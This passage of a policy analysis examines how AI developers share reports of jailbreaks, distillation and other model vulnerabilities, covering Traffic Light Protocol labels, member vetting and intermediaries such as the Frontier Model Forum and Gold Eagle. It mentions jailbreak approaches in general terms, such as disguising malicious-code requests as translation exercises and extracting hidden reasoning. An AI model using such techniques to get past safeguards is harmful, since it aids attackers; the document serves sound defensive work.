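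Whether such data falls within the agreement depends on what the distiller did. Tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning defeats a protection, so it looks like exploiting a vulnerability. Opening accounts under false names is arguably unauthorised access and therefore a threat. But a customer could pay under its own name, ask ordinary questions about mathematics, and break the terms only later by training a model on the answers. In that case, the company authorised the access, no safeguard failed, and the answers had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Only a broad reading of the agreement's categories would cover that customer.

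The Forum's published examples for the three categories don't include distillation, and its brief on distillation doesn't mention the agreement. According to Hindustan Times, the companies share only limited information on distillation because they don't know what antitrust rules allow. Meserole told Congress that guidance on this subject would be especially valuable.

The argument that sharing distillation data protects safety is that a student model can learn its teacher's skills by imitating its answers without acquiring the safeguards around them. According to the Forum, for example, a distilled model may keep strong coding abilities, which are useful for cyberattacks, while learning little or none of the teacher's safety training. Meserole described two dangers. Foreign rivals could develop models faster and let state-linked hackers use them against the United States. If the rivals also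 released those models openly, any criminal could run them and no company could intervene. An article in Just Security also raises the concern that copied capabilities will reach the Chinese military, and calls this a more fundamental reason for government action than the harm to American firms.

This mechanism is plausible, but there is less evidence that it has already caused harm. Meserole pointed out that attackers have used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that US companies accuse of distilling theirs. However, the attackers may have relied on skills that DeepSeek developed itself. Hindustan Times noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not yet shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a think tank that supports government intervention, cites clear evidence that Chinese companies are trying to distil leading American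 models, but that evidence doesn't establish how much those attempts have achieved.

There is also good evidence that the companies are protecting their revenue. Hindustan Times described a fear that imitations would undercut American products on price and draw away their customers. It also cited an estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The estimate came from an anonymous source and without a method, so the figure deserves little weight, but the loss it describes is commercial. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that training on a company's outputs for research is largely seen as legitimate as long as the researchers aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. A safety rule would use a different test, because a model can be dangerous whether or not anyone sells it.

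The Forum's definitions also depend more on permission than on danger. Distilling an open model under a permissive licence is authorised even if the company adds no safeguards. The Forum would probably call it adversarial to distil a rival's closed model against the rival's terms, however good the added safeguards are. Revenue therefore looks like a large part of the motive, though the safety argument may still hold in particular cases, especially for distillers that seek hacking skills and release their models openly.

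The list of permitted uses can't separate safety motives from commercial ones. A developer that blocks a distiller with a rival's help improves its detection of misuse, which the list allows, but it also protects its sales. A narrower rule could allow companies to share distillation data only when the distiller had sought a dangerous capability. Their response to such a proposal would show how much of their interest is in safety.

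### The Traffic Light Protocol

A limit on use doesn't determine who may see a report, as the earlier example of the contractor showed. Computer-security groups commonly settle that with the Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass information on. A British government body responsible for protecting infrastructure established it in 1999, according to SecurityWeek. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, released its own version in 2016 and the current one, TLP 2.0, in August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* sets these limits:

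| Label | To whom recipients may pass the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody. It is for the individual recipients only, or for those present if someone shares it at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in their own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in their own organisation and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partner organisations in their community, but not through publicly accessible channels |
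| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone, subject to ordinary copyright rules |

Who may be told depends on three definitions. An "organization" is a group whose members share a formal affiliation and follow common policies, and it can include the entire membership of an information-sharing body. "Clients" are people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. A "community" is a group with common goals, practices and informal trust. If the source doesn't define the community, recipients should assume it means the cybersecurity and defence community, so a report marked GREEN could reach thousands of people its author doesn't know.

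FIRST lets recipients share AMBER information with their clients so that the clients can protect themselves. This makes sense for a security firm that guards the networks of a hundred hospitals, because a warning is of limited use if the firm cannot pass it on. Among AI developers, the same rule could spread a jailbreak widely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and security services to large numbers of businesses. If a rival marked a jailbreak AMBER, any of the three could give it to a business customer who needed it to protect a chatbot. AMBER+STRICT would forbid this, but a sender who forgets to add "+STRICT" allows the wider distribution.

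Even within the permitted group, an AMBER report shouldn't circulate freely. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says both forms are meant to protect those who may receive the information and to prevent further harm. A researcher at B who would find the jailbreak interesting but has no part in fixing the model doesn't need to know about it.

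The source can also add its own restrictions, which recipients must follow. They need the source's explicit permission to share the information more widely than the label allows. A developer could therefore mark a report AMBER+STRICT, forbid recipients to use it outside their safety teams, and give advance permission to share it with one named contractor.

### Originator control

Intelligence services often require recipients to get permission before sharing information further. Under originator control, the agency that supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. The United States marks such material ORCON, and a recipient must ask the originating agency before sending it beyond the agreed recipients or using extracts in its own reports. Under a similar custom between countries, the third-party rule, a service that receives intelligence from one foreign partner doesn't pass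 it to another without the first partner's consent.

Under TLP, the originator permits sharing with a class of people in advance, and the recipient judges who belongs to it. Under originator control, the originator decides each new case, since it knows best how sensitive the information is. Originator control also covers extracts, whereas FIRST's text for TLP has no specific rule for material that a recipient derives from a labelled report. If AI developer B uses developer A's prompts to generate a thousand similar ones for training, B's set may be as useful to an attacker as A's, but FIRST does not specify whether it carries the same label.

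Originator control causes delays, which are serious when attackers are already using a jailbreak. Competitors also have reason to dislike asking for permission, because if B asks to show the prompts to a contractor, A learns that B probably has the same weakness and that it needs outside help. If the originator is anonymous, B can't send it a request at all. An intermediary could solve the last two problems by forwarding the request and the answer without names.

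### One report and four handovers

Suppose developer A sends a report containing working jailbreak prompts to an intermediary, which passes it to developer B's safety team. The team wants a contractor to test its repaired safeguards, and B stores the prompts on a cloud provider's servers. The Forum's published accounts of its agreement don't mention TLP, so this example shows only what FIRST's wording would permit if A used TLP labels.

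| Label on A's report | From the intermediary to B | Within B's safety team | B's contractor | B's cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | Only to people A has named as recipients | Only those people | No | No |
| AMBER+STRICT | Only if the members and the intermediary count as one organisation | Those who need to know | No, unless the contractor counts as part of B | No |
| AMBER | Yes, if B belongs to the same organisation or is a client | Those who need to know | No, unless the contractor counts as part of B or is its client | No, unless the provider is B's client |
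| GREEN | Yes, if B is in the community | Yes | Yes, if in the community | Yes, if in the community |
| CLEAR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even at the first handover, it is unclear who may see a report marked AMBER+STRICT, because "organization" could mean the intermediary's own staff or the whole group. If it means the staff, the intermediary can't use the report to warn anyone else. If it means the group, the report may go to every employee of every member who needs to know. A could avoid this problem by naming the companies that should receive the report, but it may still be unclear who counts as part of a company. For example, the member is Google DeepMind in the Forum's brief of May 2026, but in Meserole's testimony it is Google, which employs far more people.

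RED is likely to be impractical once the report reaches B. If A has named one engineer, she can't show the prompts to her manager or to the colleague who maintains the filter, so she can make only the repairs she can do alone. Either form of AMBER lets her involve the colleagues she needs, so it suits most reports that require work from a team.

The contractor is the hardest case. Plain AMBER lets B inform its clients, but a contractor provides a service to B rather than receiving one. FIRST's wording therefore excludes the contractor, unless it is so integrated into B that it shares B's affiliation and follows B's policies. FS-ISAC, the sharing body for financial firms, has its own version of AMBER, which lets a member inform service providers who help reduce risks to the member's organisation. B's contractor would probably qualify. An engineer who had learned TLP at a bank could therefore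 send A's prompts to the contractor in good faith, while A believed that the label prohibited it.

The cloud provider is also a supplier, so FIRST's AMBER excludes it too. But storing a file on a provider's servers may not count as disclosing it to the provider. The provider's staff can't read the prompts if B encrypts them and keeps the key, though some staff may be able to if the provider holds the key. TLP doesn't settle whether storage counts as disclosure, because FIRST did not design it to govern encryption or the handling of information.

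Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both signatories and cloud providers, so B's provider may already have received A's report. That wouldn't entitle its data-centre staff to see it, because the report would have gone to the provider's safety team and the need-to-know condition still applies inside the company.

The Forum's March 2025 announcement restricted sharing to member firms. Read literally, this would exclude the contractor and any cloud provider that isn't a member. The contract probably makes some provision for outside suppliers, because large companies depend on them so heavily, but the Forum has not disclosed one.

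Whichever label A chooses, nothing in the protocol enforces it. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) acknowledges that the protocol is "not legally binding", and FIRST makes the source responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the labels and can follow them. FIRST's text provides for no penalties, inspections or record of who has received what. A contract can make violating a label a breach of contract, and the Forum's agreement may do so. But if B's engineer sends an AMBER+STRICT report to the contractor anyway, the contractor will be able to use the prompts, and A won't be notified. A would have to find out before it could retaliate by withholding its next report from B.

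## Deciding who may join

Vetting is the check a group makes before it admits a member. A label on a report can't stop an engineer from forwarding it, so whoever shares the report has to trust that the group admitted companies that handle reports carefully. Vetting results go out of date because companies change owners, staff and products after they join.

Four schemes have published enough about their criteria to compare. Two admit members who will receive reports about flaws: the Frontier Model Forum, which vets companies for membership, and linux-distros, a private mailing list that gives the makers of Linux operating systems early warning of software vulnerabilities. The other two vet people for access to a powerful model. Anthropic chose partners for Project Glasswing, which it merged into a larger Cyber Verification Program in October 2026, and OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber,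 whose application form now uses the name Daybreak.

### What an applicant can prove

Vetting can test the six things in this table. The last column is inferred from the kind of evidence, because the schemes' public criteria give no expiry dates.

| Test | Evidence an applicant can give | How long it stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company records, a government identity document, a reference from a member | Until the company changes owner or the named person leaves |
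| Technical relevance | A model or other product that the reports would concern | Until the product falls behind or closes |
| Security practice | An outside audit, proof of secure login methods, an account of past breaches | Until the company next makes a major change to its systems or staff |
| Ability to act on a report | Dated records of past fixes | While the team that made them stays in place |
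| Conflicts of interest | A list of products, owners, investors and large customers | Until the next acquisition, investment or product launch |
| Laws the member must obey | Countries where it operates, with legal advice on any duty to disclose | Until the law changes or the company expands abroad |

Identity is the easiest criterion to check at the start. OpenAI requires an application form and a government ID check. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* also requires customers to guarantee that their answers are true and to report any important change. Failing to report one is a breach of contract. OpenAI's information therefore stays current only if customers are honest, and a customer whose new owner would disqualify it has a reason not to report the change.

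The private linux-distros list relies on personal references. In June 2017 its administrator, who writes as Solar Designer, published nine criteria for new members in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists* (Solar Designer, 2017). Someone has to vouch for at least one person on the applicant's team. The referee can be a list member or an outsider who has been active for years on the list's public counterpart, oss-security. The person who passes can then vouch for colleagues, so the group may assess only one person per team and trust that person to judge the rest.

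Technical relevance means that the applicant has a use for the reports. An ISAC admits firms from one sector, and a bank can prove that it belongs to the financial sector by showing its licence. AI developers have no equivalent licence, so the Frontier Model Forum uses a standard that rises as models improve. According to its *Our mission*, a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model only if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose the best model on the market scores 60 on some test in January 2025 and 75 in January 2026. A company whose model scores 70 qualifies in January 2026, because it only has to beat the model that scored 60 a year earlier. By January 2027, it needs a model that scores above 75. The Forum has not said whether a member that fell behind would have to leave.

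When Anthropic added partners to Project Glasswing in June 2026, it measured relevance by the harm an attack could do, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. A similar measure might suit jailbreak warnings better than the Forum's standard, because a developer with a mediocre model and 50 million users may need a warning more than one with an excellent model and few users. The Forum's standard makes more sense for reports about the most dangerous capabilities, because a weak model can't do much damage even without safeguards.

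The Frontier Model Forum's public membership criteria don't cover an applicant's security practices, which matter most for keeping other companies' secrets confidential. The Forum's *Membership* page lists three requirements: the ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of work on safety, and a commitment to take part and pay for at least three years. These criteria were already in place in September 2024, six months before the members signed the sharing agreement, so the agreement may add requirements that the Forum has not published.

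As part of their safety record, applicants must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society. This requirement has little to do with trustworthiness, since a company that kept every report confidential still couldn't join if its leaders thought those risks were exaggerated.

The nine criteria for linux-distros don't include a security audit either. Applicants must be able to handle encrypted email and accept the list's policy, which forbids them to share a report outside the team that maintains their system, even with the rest of their own organisation. If they leak a report, they must tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, then investigate. An applicant can accept the policy without having good security, so acceptance is much weaker evidence of security than an inspection would be.

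Anthropic's requirements are stricter. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the roughly 150 organisations invited in June had to meet its security requirements before they could use the model. Anthropic did not publish those requirements in full, but *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, lists some for one level of the new programme. They include verification of the company, managed credentials and a login method that resists phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away their passwords. On 1 June 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar login rule for individuals who use its most permissive models. Organisations can instead attest that they already have such protection, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). All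 these measures protect against outsiders, but they do little to prevent an authorised employee from passing something on. Some members of older groups leaked information after they had passed vetting.

### Whether a member can use a warning

Linux-distros has the clearest test of whether a member can act on what it receives. An applicant needs a public record, at least a year long, of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Solar Designer explained that members often get around seven days' advance notice, and sometimes as many as 14, which is of little use to people whose supplier takes months to fix anything. He enforced a version of this rule before he wrote it down. When a representative of Enea Linux asked about joining in 2013, Solar Designer could not quickly find any information about security fixes on the company's website. He replied in *Request for linux-distros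 list membership* (2013) that the list could not even consider the company without that information.

AI developers could supply similar evidence, but less easily. A Linux maker's fixes are public and dated, whereas an AI developer often responds to a jailbreak by changing a private filter, and outsiders can't tell when it made the change or whether the change worked. The Forum's closest equivalent to this test is asking applicants to show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's release. If a company's reviews lack that power, it could receive a warning about its next model and still release it on schedule.

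Members may also become less able to act if nobody keeps checking. Solar Designer used to test whether members were still responsive. In 2017 he proposed giving them regular jobs instead, from a list of 18 that included testing proposed fixes and watching for early leaks. If a member failed to do its job, the group would ask why. This exposed inactive members and made it harder to receive warnings without contributing. Two years later he removed two independent volunteers, Tavis Ormandy and Jason Donenfeld. He wrote in *independent volunteers on distros list* (2019) that he appreciated their help, but they had been busy elsewhere and inactive on the list. Removing them meant that fewer people could leak a report, and the list lost no active help.

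### Conflicts of interest and of law

Rival AI developers all have a commercial interest in each other's weaknesses, so a group of them can't require applicants to be free of conflicts of interest. It can only screen for unusual ones, such as that of a company that sells protection against jailbreaks and could turn confidential reports into a product. Investments also complicate vetting, because some members profit from the success of others. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

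The people who decide on applications may have conflicts of interest too. The Forum's board consists of representatives of its member firms, whose fees fund the organisation. The Forum doesn't explain who decides on new members, but an applicant's competitors probably have some influence. They might reject the applicant to protect their own secrets or to deny a rival useful warnings, and outsiders couldn't tell which motive was behind the decision.

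Linux-distros handled a similar conflict in public. In October 2023 Solar Designer, the administrator who judged membership applications, applied on behalf of his own team at CIQ, a company that works on Rocky Linux. He posted the application on the public list, where anyone could comment, and later published a summary of the responses in *linux-distros list membership application* (2023) before admitting the team. He made the final decision himself, but other people could examine the evidence and object. A group of AI developers could publish its membership decisions and reasons in the same way without revealing any flaws.

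Some laws can compel a company to give its government what it knows about security flaws, even if it promised in good faith to keep that information confidential. If a member is subject to such a law, the other members have to trust its government as well. Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, could also prevent a member from sending a report to a foreign company. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under these laws, so the Forum itself seems uncertain.

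The four schemes treat nationality differently. OpenAI forbids customers from using its programme to help sanctioned entities. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Anthropic's most permissive level. The linux-distros criteria mention neither nationality nor law. When someone who claimed to represent one of China's largest cloud providers asked to join, Solar Designer pointed to the published criteria and example applications (*How can I join the linux-distros mailing list and become a representative?*, 2023). Ignoring nationality is fairer to the applicant, but it leaves the group with no view on what a member's government might demand.

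### Why access to a model is different

A mistake in vetting is harder to correct in a sharing group than in an access programme. A company that grants access to a model can watch how people use it and cut them off. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend a customer at its sole discretion, and Anthropic's programme generally requires customers to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. A company that sends a report loses that control, because the recipient has a copy and can read it without anyone else noticing.

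The difference helps explain how OpenAI could open its programme so widely. In April 2026 it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that a company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria, including identity checks like those banks make, and planned to automate more of the process.

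Approval still involves judgement. OpenAI says on its help page that it considers an applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, neither of which an automated identity check can establish. It also warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to its most permissive cyber model. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Request Daybreak Access* form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

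Anthropic's programme now has three levels, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes:

- Defense Access is for analysing malicious software, investigating incidents and checking suspected flaws. Security teams can apply, and so can individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.
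- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organisations qualify, and a review may take a few weeks.
- Specialized Access is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic vets these applicants with the US government.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the same models are available at all three levels. The levels differ in how much the safeguards block. Anthropic tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten complex hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded and the safeguards blocked the other 46 at some point. With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked nothing and 34 attempts succeeded. It makes sense to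 spend a few days vetting applicants for Defense Access and a few weeks for Red Team Access, because an impostor with the former would gain little help with attacks of this kind, while one with the latter would gain a great deal.

Existing Glasswing members move to the top level without a new review for the models they already use. This saves work, but the earlier review can become outdated. A partner that passed in April may have changed its staff or systems by October.

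### More sensitive information for fewer members

A sharing group could use levels too, so that a company that passes only the basic checks still receives some warnings. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed such a scheme for governments, covering what the British and American AISIs should share with their counterparts in an international network. AISIs, originally called AI safety institutes, are state institutes that test advanced AI models, and the British and American ones have the best access to frontier developers.

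The scheme sorts information by whether it could contain a company's proprietary secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. Information that raises neither concern goes to the whole network. Information that clearly raises either one stays out of the network by default, although an institute might still share it with a single trusted ally. Uncertain cases need individual decisions.

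| Level | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Standards for testing models and managing risk; definitions of an AI incident; testing software | The whole network |
| "Gray Area" | Early safety research; forecasts of what models will be able to do; detailed test methods; test results once a model is public | Depends on the case |
| "High Trust" | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; test results from before a model's release; access to unreleased models; proprietary details such as model weights | Nobody by default, perhaps one trusted ally |

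Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and expects it to need frequent changes. The categories are also too broad to settle where a jailbreak belongs. A working jailbreak is a technique for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, and detailed test methods, which may include such techniques, are in the middle group. But under the second question, a powerful jailbreak would belong in the top group because criminals could use it immediately.

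One solution is to give members different parts of a report. Suppose a developer finds prompts that disguise a request for malicious code as a translation exercise. All members could receive a method for testing their resistance to disguised requests. A smaller group could learn that translation is the weak point, and only developers with strong security would get the prompts. But developers usually need the prompts to check whether a fix works. A company that received only the testing method would have to find its own prompts, and the delay would give attackers more time.

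Dividing members by trust alone also ignores who needs the information. Anthropic considers need as well as trustworthiness, giving organisations Specialized Access partly because they look after dangerous systems. A sharing group could likewise send working prompts only to developers whose models fail a first test, however trustworthy the others are. But A would then learn which of its rivals had the flaw, unless the intermediary kept the results to itself.

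### The companies and people left outside

Critics can object that a group like the Forum protects its members and leaves everyone else exposed. All six members are large American companies. Smaller developers may fail the capability test or be unable to promise three years of funding. Developers outside the United States also face legal uncertainty. Outside researchers find many of the flaws but cannot join, and the public learns only what the members choose to publish.

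A group need not exclude foreign companies. Project Glasswing's expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, and 9to5Mac (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were among them. Anthropic evidently thought it could vet foreign organisations whose help it wanted. However, it was choosing users of its own model, and many were utilities and hospitals that don't compete with it.

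It is harder to decide whether developers of open-weight models should join. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't repair their copies, and anyone with the skill can train the safeguards away. A confidential jailbreak report would therefore do less good there than at a company that controls its model. A warning about data poisoning could be more useful, because the developer could remove the harmful examples before training or releasing the next version. Meta is a member of the Forum and has released open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights doesn't in itself disqualify a company.

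Defenders of small groups reply that each additional member makes a leak more likely, a point Thurnherr makes about governments. Even a newcomer with excellent security has some chance of leaking a report. A leak would mainly harm the originator and other developers that haven't fixed the flaw, while the benefit of admission goes to the newcomer and its users. Members therefore have a selfish reason to keep the group small even when a larger one would make the public safer.

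However, a developer that isn't warned about a flaw in its model may leave it unfixed, and an attacker who wants help with a crime needs only one capable model that will provide it. If the Forum's six members all block a jailbreak but a seventh developer has never heard of it, attackers can use the seventh developer's model.

Rough numbers, all invented except the first, can illustrate the trade-off in warning an outsider. Suppose the jailbreak has a 21 per cent chance of working on the outsider's model, the lower of the transfer rates in recent tests. If it does work, the outsider has a 50 per cent chance of fixing the flaw before attackers exploit it, so a warning prevents harm about 10 per cent of the time. If the outsider has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the report, warning it is worthwhile unless a leak would do more than about ten times as much harm as an attack on its model. For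 a slow developer with only a 10 per cent chance of fixing the flaw in time, that threshold drops to about twice as much harm. On these numbers, the ability to act on a warning seems to deserve as much attention in vetting as security does, because a secure company that never fixes anything adds risk and gets little from the warning.

This calculation doesn't cover outside researchers, because they have no model to repair. The case for admitting them is that they can find related flaws and check whether fixes work. Linux-distros accepted volunteers on that basis, and Anthropic admits individual researchers to its first level. A sharing group could give researchers access only to particular cases. The public can't join a confidential group, so it depends on the members to publish a flaw once secrecy no longer protects anyone.

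### The Paris declaration

In November 2026 ten AI companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" alongside the leaders of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit names four of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. Mistral and Cohere are outside the Forum, so the declaration shows what wider membership might look like.

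The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, provide early warnings, and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. These commitments overlap with the Forum's agreement but are much more general. BetaKit describes no confidential channel between the signatories and does not specify who would receive the early warnings or how anyone would enforce the promises.

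Google and Meta, two of the Forum's six members, had not signed the Paris declaration, and neither had the US and Chinese governments. A warning sent only to the signatories would reach Mistral and Cohere but not Google or Meta. Neither group covers the whole industry, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek would probably be left out of any group American companies formed to share their most sensitive reports.

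Companies could also be more guarded with six governments present. A company might readily promise national leaders a general account of its model's risks but refuse to send them a working jailbreak.

The declaration is only a limited test of whether the Forum could widen its membership. Mistral and Cohere were willing to make public safety commitments together with two of the Forum's members, which removes one possible reason for excluding them. But the declaration remains open to new endorsements, and signing it does not show how secure a company is or how quickly it fixes flaws, which an originator would need to know before sending either company a report. The Forum's planned pilot with developers outside its membership would be a better test if the Forum published its criteria for choosing them.

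## The organisation in the middle

A developer that wants to warn its rivals has to decide which of them to trust with the details and how much it can safely reveal about itself. An intermediary, which receives reports from members and passes them on under agreed rules, can do most of this work once for the whole group. The Frontier Model Forum has that role under its members' agreement. It hasn't published its procedures, but the task itself and the practice of older intermediaries show roughly what those procedures need to include.

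### From the sender to the fix

Suppose developer A finds prompts that get its new coding model to write malicious software, and reports them to an intermediary. The intermediary's work then has six steps:

1. It confirms that the report comes from A, since an attacker posing as A could send the other members false warnings.
2. It checks that the prompts work, and compares them with earlier reports so that members don't investigate the same flaw twice.
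3. It replaces A's name with a case number and keeps a private record of who sent the report.
4. It removes commercial details, such as the model's launch date, and keeps what recipients need to reproduce the flaw.
5. It chooses recipients, following any conditions A has set and considering which members' models could have the same flaw.
6. It asks the recipients whether the prompts worked on their models and when they fixed the problem, then tells A what it can.

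Some intermediaries deliberately don't vet the people who send them reports. The CERT Coordination Center runs an online platform called VINCE, where anyone can report a software vulnerability. *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, explains that people may report anonymously or leave contact details if they want to join the discussions with vendors and researchers. This brings in reports from strangers who would never pass vetting, but the center can't assume they are competent. In a closed group, the sender can be anonymous to the recipients but known to the intermediary, and must then trust the intermediary's staff to keep the secret.

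Checking reports centrally saves labour. If six members send 30 reports a month between them and each recipient checks every report itself, the group does 150 checks, whereas an intermediary would do 30. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026 that a body which did this well for software flaws "would convert AI noise into defensive signal". Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, thought the need for central checks was fading because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from false ones generated by AI models.

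Jailbreaks are harder to check than software flaws. An analyst can usually reproduce a software flaw on a copy of the program, but a jailbreak may work in only one attempt in four, and perhaps only on a model that A hasn't released. Without access to that model, the intermediary has to rely on A's account.

The intermediary also needs enough analysts. If it can check 30 reports a week but receives 50, after ten weeks 200 reports will be waiting, and a new one will wait nearly seven weeks. Moussouris feared such delays at CERT/CC, which she thought lacked the money for enough analysts to run a large government programme. An intermediary can put urgent reports first, but someone has to read every report to identify the urgent ones.

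Removing the commercial details takes technical judgement. A's report might read: "Our coding model, due in March, failed in 12 of 50 attempts after we relaxed a filter for business customers." The intermediary could shorten this to "A coding model failed in about a quarter of attempts." That hides A's plans but also the relaxed filter, which is probably the cause and the first thing a recipient should look at. Even the short version may identify A. If only two members sell coding models, the other one will know who sent the report. A should therefore approve the edited version before anyone else sees it.

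The last step shows whether a warning made anyone safer. It also produces a list of companies that still have the flaw, which would be more useful to an attacker than the prompts alone.

### Fewer agreements and a richer target

People often argue that a hub reduces the number of agreements firms need. If every firm signs an agreement with every other, *n* firms need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. With a hub, each firm needs only one.

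| Firms | Agreements between pairs of firms | Agreements with a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 7 | 21 | 7 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

The hub doesn't reduce the number of agreements needed among three firms, but it greatly reduces the number needed among twenty. It also makes it easier to add members, because a seventh firm would negotiate with one organisation instead of six rivals.

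This comparison overstates the hub's advantage, though, because six firms could all sign one common contract and send reports to each other directly. Most of the legal saving comes from the common contract. The hub's own contribution is the daily work of checking reports and protecting their sources, which a contract can't do by itself.

In return, the members put many secrets in one place. How much this matters depends on how widely the hub distributes reports. Suppose six firms each contribute ten reports a year. If every report goes to every member, each firm holds all 60, and a thief gets as many reports by breaking into any member as by breaking into the hub. If each report goes only to the two rivals that most need it, the average firm holds 30, ten of its own and 20 from others, while the hub still holds 60. With 20 firms and the same rule, the average firm still holds 30, but the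 hub holds 200. Limiting distribution therefore protects reports from careless members but makes the hub a more attractive target than any member. The hub also has the senders' names and the list of unfixed models.

Moussouris made a similar criticism of VINCE, the platform the US government has chosen for collecting reports of important software flaws. She asked why hackers would attack more than a thousand separate projects and companies if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". A software intermediary can limit the danger by deleting its working files once users have installed the patch. Deleting files is harder with model vulnerabilities, because members may want the prompts for testing as long as the model is in service. The Forum hasn't disclosed whether it keeps copies of the reports that pass through it.

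### Seven designs

By December 2026, several organisations were doing parts of this work or planning to. In the table, "compel" means the power, other than a court's, to give the body orders. Some entries are inferences, because the organisers have not settled or published their arrangements.

| Body and status | Who controls it | Who pays | What it carries | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
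| Frontier Model Forum, operating | A board of member firms | Member firms | Model vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Its members |
| Sector ISAC, such as IT-ISAC for information technology, operating | Usually its members | Usually its members, sometimes with government help | Threats to one sector, including attacks that use AI | Its members |
| CERT/CC, operating | Carnegie Mellon University | Mainly the US government | Software vulnerabilities and some jailbreaks | Its government sponsors, within their contracts |
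| AI-ISAC, planned | Undecided | Undecided | Threats to AI security | Undecided |
| Gold Eagle, launched in July 2026 | The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | Mainly the US government | Software vulnerabilities, mostly found with AI | The US government |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange, proposed | An independent body, according to the draft | Not announced | AI security incidents and near misses | No single vendor, according to the draft |
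| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Probably Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Probably its founders | Safety standards, perhaps with incident reports | No government, under the current plan |

Only the Forum was built to pass model vulnerabilities between competing developers. CERT/CC has also relayed jailbreaks, but it publishes its notices. The four newer schemes mostly handle other things, so they overlap with the Forum less than their names suggest.

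### What the US government has built

Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse, an office that collects reports from many sources and sends them to whoever can act on them. President Trump called for it on 2 June 2026 in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the Treasury 30 days to form it in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities. The order covers finding, checking and repairing software vulnerabilities.

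The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, on 14 July. Reports come in through VINCE, where software sorts and ranks them before CERT/CC's analysts decide whether to coordinate disclosure. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, engineers from government and industry then decide what to fix first. A senior official said the clearinghouse was already taking in vulnerabilities while its administrators were still creating a system to distribute them without leaks. It would have been better to finish that system first, though the order may have reflected how fast the flaws were arriving.

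Outsiders know little about who takes part in Gold Eagle, the White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The White House declined to identify the companies, Gold reported for CNN in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to join. It added that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them.

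Companies may hesitate to report flaws that have no fix yet. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about the protection they would receive. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's advice published by Mondaq, recommends looking at the contractual terms of participation as well as the 2015 law that shields companies which share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire in December 2026, and the official who briefed reporters in July said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

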